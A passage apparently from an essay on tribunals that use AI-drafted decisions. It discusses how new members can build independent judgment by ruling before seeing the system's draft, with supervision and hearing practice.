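New members present a harder problem because they have not yet developed the skill. A member with twenty years of hearings can compare a draft with hundreds of cases she decided herself, but a member who has seen a draft with every file since her first day can compare it only with other drafts. The newer member would still look competent in any check based on agreement.

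A tribunal could therefore have new members decide appeals without drafts until an experienced colleague who reads their reasons rarely finds an important omission. This might take a few hundred appeals, though that number is a guess. The system can still help at this stage if trainees see its draft only after writing their own ruling. In Portela and colleagues' focus groups, professionals saw value in algorithmic support for training and for double-checking difficult cases. A trainee could compare her ruling with the draft and discuss the differences with her supervisor. Without the supervisor, she might just learn to predict the draft, which would raise her blind agreement but teach her very little about late appeals.

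Courses on how to use the system are also useful, but they teach a different skill from judging a case. In the Pakistan experiment, judges trained to use the tool more often decided before asking it for text, but nobody tested how well they judged without it. A new member also needs practice in questioning people at hearings and deciding whether she believes them, for example when a man who reads little English says he was told he had more time.
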